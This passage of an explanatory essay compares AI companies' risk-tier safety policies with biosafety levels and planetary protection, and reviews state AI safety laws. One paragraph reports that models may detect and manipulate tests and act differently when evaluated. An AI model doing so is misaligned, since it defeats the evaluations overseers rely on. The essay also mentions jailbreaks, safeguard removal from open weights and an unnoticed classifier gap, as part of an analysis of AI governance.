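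There could also be good reasons to lower the tier for a capability that has not changed. If most software no longer contained the flaws a model could find, its skill at finding them would matter less, just as a vaccine makes a virus less dangerous to laboratory staff. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it can in practice only lower the tier. Anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so the company cannot contain the model again after a mistake.

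### Does the analogy hold?

The best argument for borrowing from older schemes is that they set the response to a danger before anyone is under pressure. A company that has written down what it will do at a threshold will find it harder to make excuses when it gets there. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a past success of its policy, and the ASL-3 safeguards support that view. Tiers also keep the burden in proportion to the danger. A weak chatbot does not need the security of a model that can break into hospitals' computers, just as a mission to Mercury does not need a sterile drill.

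#### There are no agreed risk groups for AI

Biosafety levels rely on a long record of which pathogens have infected people and how severe the illnesses were. AI companies are mostly trying to prevent events that have never happened, so they have no comparable record for setting thresholds.

Planetary protection shows that a scheme can work without a confirmed example of the hazard. Nobody has found a Martian microbe, but COSPAR's members have still been able to agree on a category for Mars landers because they share a public standard and argue about the same published evidence. AI companies are closest to this in biology, where Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern help for people without expert training.

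OpenAI and Anthropic are much further apart on cybersecurity. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for it, but it is not among the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, so a model could be Critical at OpenAI and have no cybersecurity tier at Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a personal summary of the policy, notes that this was a separate judgement about cyber risk which the policy did not require. The decision was cautious, but it depended on the company's discretion.

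#### Capabilities can change after classification

A model can become more capable without further training if people give it better tools, better instructions or more time to work on a problem. Users can also find jailbreaks. A tier assigned on release day may therefore be wrong six months later.

Pathogens change too, so biosafety rules require a new assessment for a modified strain. AI companies retest their models for the same reason. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, while a mission team cannot clean a spacecraft on its way to Mars. The objection is much stronger for models with public weights.

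Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a related difficulty with no counterpart in the other schemes. Spore counts miss many microbes, but counting doesn't change how bacteria behave. If a model behaves differently when tested, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety, and running the same test more often won't help. Testers can partly get around this by examining the model's internal activity or by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

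#### The classifier has a commercial stake

An AI company can lose customers and investors by giving its own model a strict classification. Space agencies also want their missions to fly, but they don't usually compete with rivals to launch the same mission first.

The changes in definition make this objection more convincing. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July 2026, while measured progress was approaching it. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is dramatically speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of a self-reinforcing process and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". That explanation is reasonable, but the change would be more reassuring if someone outside Anthropic had approved it.

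There is also evidence that safeguards can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The model kept the same safety-level label throughout. NASA's lunar laboratory likewise had a certificate of readiness while its autoclaves leaked.

In reply, the companies can point to costly decisions. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold, and Anthropic paused general releases less than two weeks after selling shares to the public. They also let outsiders check some of their work. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports, and METR has publicly disagreed with the company. This is more scrutiny than many laboratories get when they choose a biosafety level. But Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, and METR could not overrule Anthropic's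 decision.

### What state laws require of the frameworks

Three American states have made parts of these voluntary frameworks legally binding. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

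Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

These laws give company frameworks a legal force that COSPAR's policy lacks, but they largely let the companies set the thresholds. A comparable law for space agencies would require each agency to obey planetary protection rules it wrote itself. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, which may encourage vaguer promises. Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can contain goals that the company does not want to be legally bound by.

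An audit can show whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept its safeguards working, so it might have caught the gap in Anthropic's classifiers sooner. It is less useful for deciding whether a threshold was in the right place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes federal rules that would deal with more of this problem, including mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.
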